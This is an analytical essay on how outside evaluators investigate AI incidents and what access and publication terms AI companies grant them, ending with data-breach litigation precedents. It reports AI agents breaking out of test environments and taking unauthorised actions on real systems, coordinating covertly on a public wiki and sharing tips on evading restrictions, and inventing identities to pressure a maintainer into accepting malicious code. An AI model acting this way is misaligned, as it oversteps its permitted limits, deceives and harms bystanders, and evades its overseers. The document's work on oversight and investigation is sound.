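Anthropic did not use its veto in March or May, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. METR was allowed to tell people that each review was under way, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared. A veto can still influence a reviewer even if it is never used, but there is no sign that it made METR timid in May, when METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion.

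METR takes no fees for this work, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that it uses the access and tokens it gets from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A dispute over one redaction could therefore put that research and engineering at risk, as well as the next review.

Outside review is also largely the company's choice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discussed that report, but METR later examined it at Anthropic's invitation.

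Anthropic's technical staff can also read the redacted passages, and one of them might notice a false label. In 2025, METR asked whether any employee had raised concerns about the risk report through the company's whistleblowing procedure. Anthropic replied that the procedure covered the report and that the company had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risk. This is reassuring, although the answer came from the company under review.

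A second outside reviewer would be a better check. If two organisations read the same redacted evidence and wrote separate conclusions, readers could see how much the conclusions depended on the reviewer. For evidence as ambiguous as METR's in November, a disagreement would be informative even if neither organisation could explain it in full.

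## The access agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators, usually called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on 12 September, but two months later thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had not fulfilled it. A company that already has embedded evaluators when an incident happens does not need to negotiate access while dealing with the damage.

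When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and METR (2026) told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Some of the autumn agreements gave companies less control over wording than this, but the companies kept a great deal of control over evidence.

### Anthropic's four incidents and METR's investigation

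On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic announced that it had found incidents of its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of test transcripts found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems without authorisation. In September the company added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

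The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review.

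Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents this search missed, and checking transcripts at random would hardly help. If METR read a random sample of 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic did not flag and found nothing wrong, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.1% contained unauthorised actions (the limit is about 3/*n* for a sample of *n* with no positive cases). That would still allow for up to about 472,000 such transcripts. Random sampling worked for the Hugging Face investigators because they wanted to know whether they had most of the messages, but it is nearly useless for finding a handful of incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts.

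Investigators would learn more by testing the search itself. They could write a few dozen transcripts in which an agent breaks into a real system, mix them in with the others, and count how many the search flags. The January incident was in effect such a test, and the review Anthropic announced in July failed it, unless that review did not cover the relevant transcripts.

In September Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its models' unauthorised actions. The agreement gave METR an initial eight weeks and transcripts from beyond the incident window, and it allowed employees to share confidential information. On paper, all three terms are better than those OpenAI had offered for the Hugging Face investigation, which began as a single two-day visit and covered dates OpenAI chose. Eight weeks is also closer to what METR thinks is necessary. In the July proposal described by The Decoder, METR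 acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident's root causes could take weeks or months.

The January incident shows why the wider range of transcripts matters. If Anthropic had limited METR to the period around the three incidents it knew about in July, METR could easily have missed this fourth one. The permission for employees matters because they normally have a duty of confidentiality, which an engineer might otherwise breach by answering an outsider's question frankly. However, an agreement with Anthropic does not by itself oblige the partner that built the tests to hand over its own records, which may document the configuration mistake better.

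METR was still investigating the incidents on 5 October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It is unclear whether METR has published its findings since then, or how much Anthropic may redact. The report METR published on 5 November came from a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. If the same clause applies to the incident investigation, METR could have excellent access and still publish very little evidence.

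### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, published on 22 October, combined unusually deep access with very little disclosure. One researcher from each organisation had access for three weeks to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building, The Straits Times reported.

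Only OpenAI received the 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions OpenAI made to the public summary. Readers of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were better informed, because it opened with a redaction statement covering all four AI companies in the report, like the statement in the Hugging Face report. Without such a statement, readers of the October summary cannot tell whether it is short because the evaluators wrote it that way or because OpenAI removed something.

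OpenAI had a good security reason to keep the full report private while the weaknesses it described were unfixed. That reason became less compelling once OpenAI had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards. OpenAI told the evaluators it had done so, but they had not verified the fixes. Security never justified concealing the redactions, because a sentence saying that OpenAI had removed two paragraphs would not help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

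### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess the company's models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it and other AI companies had signed in September.

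Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has the longest engagement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence includes code, datasets, and reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning and rewards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

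Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, agreed to a much shorter and narrower review. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.

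METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, sample versions of the model from different points in training, read records of the model's work and examine what OpenAI's monitors flagged. A second assessment, of the monitoring itself, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

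OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as its example. A study of one training run may well uncover incidents, but it is a poor way to investigate an incident that happened outside that run.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish what it learns, but of the four engagements, this one looks the most like technical help rather than an outside check.

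The table compares the access in four of the autumn agreements.

| Agreement | Length | Material | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eight weeks at first | Transcripts from beyond the incident window | Employees may share confidential information |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
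| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Alignment tests, their results and selected models | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |

### Who may speak to the assessors

Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses the interviewees. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who thinks that only two of the four assessors can talk to employees. Her count seems to fit OpenAI's descriptions, which mention conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but list only models and records for METR. If she is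 right, METR has lost the access to employees it had in August, when it could question nine of OpenAI's researchers about the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at Larch tells embedded evaluators that a manager saw a warning about the clinic agent and ignored it. Under terms like Apollo's, the evaluators could publish this if Larch confirmed it, or if they found the warning and the manager's reply in the company's records. Otherwise readers would learn only that Larch had declined to confirm something relevant. An engineer can be mistaken, so the clause sensibly gives Larch a chance to correct a false story before publication, but it also lets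 Larch keep the details of a true story from readers if the records don't corroborate it.

The manager's reply would probably be in the company's messaging system. According to Von Arx, none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack, which makes it much harder for them to confirm a conversation from the records. Slack would be particularly useful after an incident. For example, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call team advised that a suspicious test did not need to stop, and assessors could not learn why from the agents' transcripts.

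OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Thezvi writes that they were ostensibly dismissed for some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration, and that this could have a chilling effect whether or not the decision was justified. Employees who aren't sure what the rules allow have reason to say less. Anthropic's permission for employees to share confidential information with METR addresses this problem, provided that employees trust it.

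### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the remaining questions, and each will identify questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls this right to describe the conditions it works under "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot.

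These terms are better than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood for the October summary. They also improve in one respect on the Hugging Face agreement, which let OpenAI redact any non-public information for any reason. The ban on removing a finding because it is unfavourable offers limited protection, because an embarrassing passage about training is usually also confidential, and OpenAI can cite confidentiality without discussing its other motives.

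Apollo can judge a redaction because it has read the passage, but it is in a weaker position when OpenAI declines to hand over material. OpenAI may do this for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they might be unfavourable, although Apollo would have to take OpenAI's word that it had kept to this.

The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Thezvi reports that Transluce cannot publicly share results about internal-only models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so under a similar rule investigators could have published almost nothing about them.

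Publication terms for routine model evaluations did not improve everywhere. In autumn, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. That approval made the terms slightly better than those METR had with OpenAI in June, but readers still cannot tell METR's wording from Anthropic's.

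California sued OpenAI at about the time of the November announcement. ITPro reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit gives OpenAI another reason to be careful about what the assessors put in writing, since a report on misbehaviour during training could interest the state's lawyers.

### The promise of employee-like access

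OpenAI's critics mostly compare the November terms with Altman's pledge, and the terms do fall short of it. An employee can message colleagues without asking permission and usually stays longer than four months. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly.

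The assessors had asked for similar access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and that testing a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wanted evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted less access, in a pilot it described as an ambitious first step. METR wrote in October that independent experiments would ideally be done with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

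OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, and access to intermediate versions of unreleased models is certainly more than most evaluators had a year earlier, but the access still differs from what Altman promised.

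Thezvi criticises the four assessments because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This criticism matters more for incidents, since an assessor could spend months examining a model's behaviour without learning whether staff responded properly to the last alert.

### Secrets that could reach competitors

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, as Reuters reported in October. METR, for example, studied data on Anthropic's unreleased models between August and October, and in November it agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Information could leak without anyone stealing a file, because a researcher who had seen one company abandon a training method would find it hard to forget that when talking to engineers at the other.

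Escorts and company-issued devices prevent people from copying files, but not from remembering what they saw. METR also uses information barriers, which restrict sensitive data to the staff who need it. Strict barriers between clients would reduce the risk further but make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the most useful things an outside body can do.

The companies already accept a similar risk from their own staff. Researchers move between AI companies, as John Schulman did when he left OpenAI, and they take far more knowledge with them than an evaluator could gather in six weeks. The worry can still be reasonable, but it is a weak argument for refusing access altogether.

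Keeping all the evidence on the company's premises also makes the findings harder to check later. Once the evaluators leave, they cannot reopen a transcript to see whether they misread it. They could at least take hashes of the files they relied on, so that a later team could confirm it was reading the same files.

### Attacks on METR's systems

In February 2026 METR described publicly how it protects confidential information. Its controls contributed to its Type I certification under SOC 2, a common security standard. In a Type I examination, an auditor assesses how an organisation has designed its controls at one point in time. A Type II examination would also test whether the controls had worked over several months.

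METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that it had two notable security incidents in the spring. Its post sorts the data it holds into four categories, from published material to "highly sensitive information". The third category covers outputs from private models and chains of thought that the developer hides from ordinary users. The fourth includes training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Most evidence from an incident investigation would therefore fall into the two most sensitive categories.

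In March, attackers found an application that a METR researcher had put online. A flaw had silently disabled its login check. The attackers obtained a key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks. They consumed credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice sooner partly because its own evaluations use so much computing power that heavy use looked normal. The attackers obtained no sensitive data because the researcher had no access to any.

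The second incident involved data closer to the evidence that companies worry about. In May, after a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public services, including a tool for viewing published transcripts. The tool had a flaw that could have let an outsider read unpublished data. METR put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw, and learned of it only when an independent security researcher reported it. The database behind the tool should have contained nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included some data from sensitive models.

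The attackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data. The security firm Calif helped investigate both incidents. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications to a separate environment.

Readers have to trust METR's account of these incidents much as they have to trust an AI company's. METR published a summary without the underlying logs, after showing the post to several AI companies and changing some wording at their suggestion. Still, it volunteered embarrassing details of its own mistake, including that it had put a vulnerable tool back online.

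The incidents strengthen the case for leaving the most sensitive transcripts on the company's premises. A small nonprofit that holds material from several AI companies is an attractive target, and it has less money for security than they do. But the AI companies can be breached too. The Next Web notes that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

### Commercial ties

A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, does not seem to meet that condition. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. According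 to Tom's Guide, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, which gives it some protection that a small evaluator lacks. The joint business is a bigger concern, because publishing a finding that Anthropic had handled an incident badly could hurt sales of a product line that both companies profit from. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

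Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar question. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money is evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might receive another offer.

The letter's rule may not cover Apollo's research relationship with OpenAI. The two have together tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, and Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages closely related behaviour. That experience should help Apollo find problems quickly, but it could also make Apollo slower to notice a weakness in an approach it helped to develop.

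OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which typically bar people from taking certain jobs for a set time after an assignment. Cooling-off periods can reduce the risk that an evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI will be too lenient, and the risk that one who leaves for a competitor will take OpenAI's secrets along.

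## Investigations built on evidence the company did not supply

Investigators who work from an AI company's records have to accept its terms, and those terms have kept much of the evidence private. In two investigations from the summer of 2026, investigators got their evidence without asking an AI company for it. Researchers found messages that AI agents had left on a public website, and a government institute examined what agents had done during its own tests.

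### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. In late August, according to Reuters, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki. On 4 September they published a report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

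The agents used the wiki to give each other answers, apparently because their tasks had a time limit, and to trade tips on evading restrictions. Willison (2026) summarises the researchers' timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

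The researchers also published the data they had collected. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, they redacted it because the original server logs exposed IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. On the day the report came out, Willison turned the data into a database that anyone could download and search, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

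Public data make some mistakes easy to catch. The OECD's online incident monitor has two entries on the case, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Anyone can see from the wiki's edit history that both dates are wrong.

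### Who ran the agents

About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, for example "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence on its own because anyone can choose a username. Other companies' models also sometimes produce text identifying themselves as OpenAI models, probably because their training data include ChatGPT output.

The server logs helped a little more. ICT Business reports that 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. But this does not make it 98.5% likely that OpenAI ran the agents, because many other organisations use Azure too. Bayes' rule gives the right way to weigh such evidence:

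$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Here *H* is the hypothesis that OpenAI ran the agents, ¬*H* is the hypothesis that someone else did, and *E* is the evidence that the edits came from Azure. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing Azure traffic is 90% if OpenAI ran the agents and 30% if it did not. The evidence then triples the odds, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should raise the probability that OpenAI ran the agents to 75%. The large number of edits adds little, because whoever ran the agents probably ran most of them on the same cloud service.

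The best evidence was that, according to tbreak, the wiki received visits from OpenAI IP addresses on 21 June and the agents' activity dropped afterwards. An impostor could have picked the usernames and rented the servers, but would have struggled to get OpenAI to visit the site just before the agents stopped. An OpenAI employee might have come across the posts by chance, but that would not explain why the agents stopped. Together, the three pieces of evidence made a strong circumstantial case.

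OpenAI initially declined to confirm the researchers' findings. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the company said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused to share one. On 5 September, Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. The acknowledgement is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from a false one, but it does not establish that OpenAI's agents made every edit. OpenAI also rejected an outside expert's description of the activity as a hacking attempt.

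The wiki data don't establish what OpenAI knew or when. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity "weeks ago" and kept quiet about it, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The visits on 21 June took place almost eleven weeks before the report, but server logs can't show whether a visitor told anyone.

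### Missing instructions and reasoning

Journalists disagreed about what the agents had been trying to do. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) suggested that OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking skills, while Willison thought they were working on a web research benchmark. Willison's explanation better fits the timed web-retrieval tasks that the researchers inferred from the messages. The researchers did not establish exactly which test or training task it was, which the agents' instructions would have shown.

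Willison also wondered how the agents chose this wiki. He suggested that training might have taught later agents where to look, and wanted OpenAI to confirm whether it had. An outsider cannot find that out from a wiki's edit history.

The agents' posts are also an unreliable guide to their reasoning, because the agents wrote them for other agents. The Hugging Face investigators had the raw chain of thought, as Redwood Research noted, so they could compare it with the posts, which the wiki researchers could not do. The wiki researchers counted more than 3,700 names on the site, but an agent can use several names, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents had the same task and never posted.

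### The UK institute's investigation of its own tests

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had more complete records because it had run the agents itself. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project, and stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at simulated hacking challenges. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

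AISI wrote that the overwhelming majority of the 122 runs went as intended, but the run counts it published for the two models that took unsanctioned actions are less reassuring. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%).

These rates may not hold elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the code-sharing site where it had proposed the malicious code, and later agents found and used them, so a single agent's decision could have increased the number of bad runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

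The institute also released a technical report, which is 35 pages long according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Willison describes a diagram from the report that follows the most serious case over 34.5 hours and quotes some of the agent's public messages. AISI replaced the names of people and accounts with labels such as "PERSON_C", presumably to protect bystanders. The diagram only summarizes the model's reasoning.

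AISI's blog post does not explain why AISI summarised the reasoning. AISI may have wanted to save space or avoid publishing useful attack methods, or the model's developer may have objected to releasing the original. Shepparton News reports that AISI gets access to advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies, so AISI has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with them, even when it owns the test records.

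### Tester and investigator

AISI was investigating an incident that its own decisions had helped cause. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge.

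AISI disclosed all of this and admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. But it also judged how much its own mistakes were to blame. It argues that the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents acted the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task. The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how many runs were of each kind, and the blog post gives neither number. Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters.

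AISI's job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI models, so it has a reason to emphasise what the agent did over how AISI set up the test. Its post describes AISI as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", but an outside assessment would be more convincing. Reporters could not question the account much further because AISI declined interviews and the government made no staff available, according to Scientific American.

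AISI has less reason than a company to protect or promote the models. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of disclosing their own incidents as a publicity stunt to show how powerful their tools were. That suspicion is less plausible for AISI, which sells no models. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still working out its scope when the incident report appeared. The review would be most useful if METR could read every transcript and publish its conclusions without AISI's approval.

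### What each kind of evidence supports

| Question | DseWiki's public data | AISI's test records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents post? | Much of it is public, though the moderator deleted some pages | AISI has the full record and published parts |
| Which model did they run on? | Unknown | AISI named the models |
| What were their instructions? | Researchers had to infer them | AISI wrote them |
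| How did they reason? | Only their messages to each other offer clues | AISI could study this and published summaries |
| How common was the behaviour? | Unknown, because nobody can count the agents that never posted | 10 of 122 runs, in unusual conditions |
| How did training contribute? | Unknown | AISI would need the developers' records |
| Can a stranger recheck the findings? | Yes, for the messages and dates | Only in part |

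Internal records can change how outsiders interpret an event they saw themselves. Anyone who read the malicious proposal on GitHub could have concluded that the agent had deliberately picked an unrelated developer to attack. According to SC Media, AISI's records showed that the agent had mistakenly connected the project with its test because the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already found in its test environment.

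Even with those records, AISI could not establish when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. More evidence from the same runs might not resolve this, since a chain of thought can be misleading. New experiments might help, but AISI would need continued access to the model to run them.

### Privacy, notice and website rules

Investigators who have signed no contract can still harm people by publishing what they find. The original wiki logs were public, but removing IP addresses from the data was still a sensible precaution because a searchable copy attracts far more readers than an old server log. Fortune (2026) reports that a public log on another affected site contained a user's access key. An investigator who finds such a key should warn its owner before telling anyone else where the log is.

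Pseudonyms offer little protection when the original conversation was public. AISI called one bystander PERSON_C, but SC Media published his surname and the names of the projects involved. He had recognised the malicious code and warned others, so he may have been happy to take the credit, but someone who had fallen for the attack might not have wanted to be named.

AISI told GitHub about the attack before publishing its report and contacted other affected parties. GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Removing malicious code protects other users but takes away public evidence that outsiders could have compared with AISI's report. An investigator can reduce this loss by saving a dated copy before the removal and publishing its hash.

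The wiki researchers gave their report to Reuters before publication but, according to OpenAI, would not show it to the company. This kept OpenAI from pressing for changes. Such pressure is a reasonable concern, since the Hugging Face investigators revised their emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. But it also kept OpenAI from correcting any mistakes before publication. Giving the company a day or two to reply, with no right to edit, would probably have been fairer, with little downside for the researchers.

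Notifying the owners of small websites can be harder. In a later report, Reuters listed other sites that agents had allegedly used, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. None of those owners replied to Reuters. If nobody maintains a site any more, publishing its address may mainly help others misuse it.

Many websites' terms of use forbid bulk automated copying, even of public pages, so an investigator who collects a complete edit history may break them. Reading a few pages by hand is safer but gives a much poorer sample. An investigator who accuses the wrong company could also be sued for defamation.

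The risk of a wrong accusation grew as more people joined the search. By 10 September, the researchers had added ten websites to their report, and a volunteer group called Swarmchasers said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that most of these finds consisted of a few posts, that much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, though it promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

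On 9 September, without waiting for that framework, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had disclosed, including the hijacking of public websites. He had good reason for concern, because OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had used wikis in this way, but the evidence for many of the other sites was much weaker.

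A few posts are not enough to support the reasoning that worked for DseWiki, which relied on thousands of edits, server logs and the timing of OpenAI's visits. Usernames became less useful as evidence after 4 September because news reports had printed several of them, and any prankster could copy one. Older posts are harder to dismiss as imitations, if the website's dates are reliable.

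## Data-breach lawsuits that reached the investigators' reports

Companies that lose their customers' data have been hiring outside investigators for much longer than AI companies have. The customers often sue, and a judge may then have to decide whether they can read the investigators' reports. In several prominent US cases the judge ruled that they could, and many companies' lawyers have responded by asking investigators to write less.

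In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. The main exceptions are privilege, which covers confidential communications about legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers documents prepared because a lawsuit was expected. To withhold a document, a company must show that one of these applies. According to Boasberg (2021), in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC*, a judge can override work-product protection if the other side needs the document enough, but privilege is absolute.

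A company can also lose protection through waiver, usually by showing the document to an outsider. Showing a lawyer's advice to someone who isn't helping the lawyer normally waives privilege. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company generally waives it only by giving the document to its opponent or to someone likely to pass it to the opponent.

### The Capital One report

Capital One, an American bank, signed a contract with the security firm Mandiant in 2015 so that the bank could respond quickly to a future breach. Under a work order from January 2019, Mandiant would investigate any incident, help repair the damage and write a final report. Capital One paid a retainer, which it classed as a "business critical" expense.

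In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on 20 July, and four days later the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement. Mandiant would provide the same services on the same payment terms, but the lawyers would direct the work and receive the report. The bank announced the breach on 29 July, and the first lawsuit followed a day later.

Mandiant issued its report in September, and Debevoise passed it to the bank's legal department and board. It then went to others, including about fifty employees, four financial regulators and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, according to extracts from the magistrate judge's ruling published by the law firm Severson. The bank did not explain why each recipient needed a copy. It paid Mandiant from the retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget, and relabelled the payments as legal expenses that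 December.

When the customers asked for the report, the bank claimed work-product protection. Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand it over in May 2020, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order a month later. Trenga's opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, sets out a test with two questions:

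1. Was litigation a real likelihood, and not merely a possibility, when Mandiant wrote the report?
2. Would Mandiant have written it in essentially the same form if nobody had expected litigation?

To withhold the report, the bank had to show that it had expected lawsuits and that the report would have been substantially different without them. Nobody disputed the first point. On the second, the bank argued that a report for business purposes would have been very different because it would have concentrated on repairs. Trenga called this argument "hollow" because the agreements from before and after the breach described identical services. The bank had already contracted with Mandiant for this information, and after the breach it arranged to get the same information through its lawyers.

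The long list of recipients counted against the bank as evidence that it needed the report for business. Neither judge treated sharing the report as a waiver. Anderson said that giving it to regulators and an accountant "may not necessarily constitute a waiver", and Trenga did not need to decide the question.

Anderson refused the customers' request for materials "related" to the report, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*. Trenga also ordered the bank to produce the report under a protective order, which typically restricts who may read a document and what they may do with it. The customers' lawyers could therefore use the report in court, but other security researchers did not get access to it.

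### Clark Hill and Rutter's

Some companies had protected their reports from disclosure. The credit bureau Experian succeeded partly because it had withheld the full report from its own incident-response team. The retailer Target had run two investigations, one to fix the problem and one to inform its lawyers, and a judge protected the second. Two rulings in 2021 made these precedents harder to rely on.

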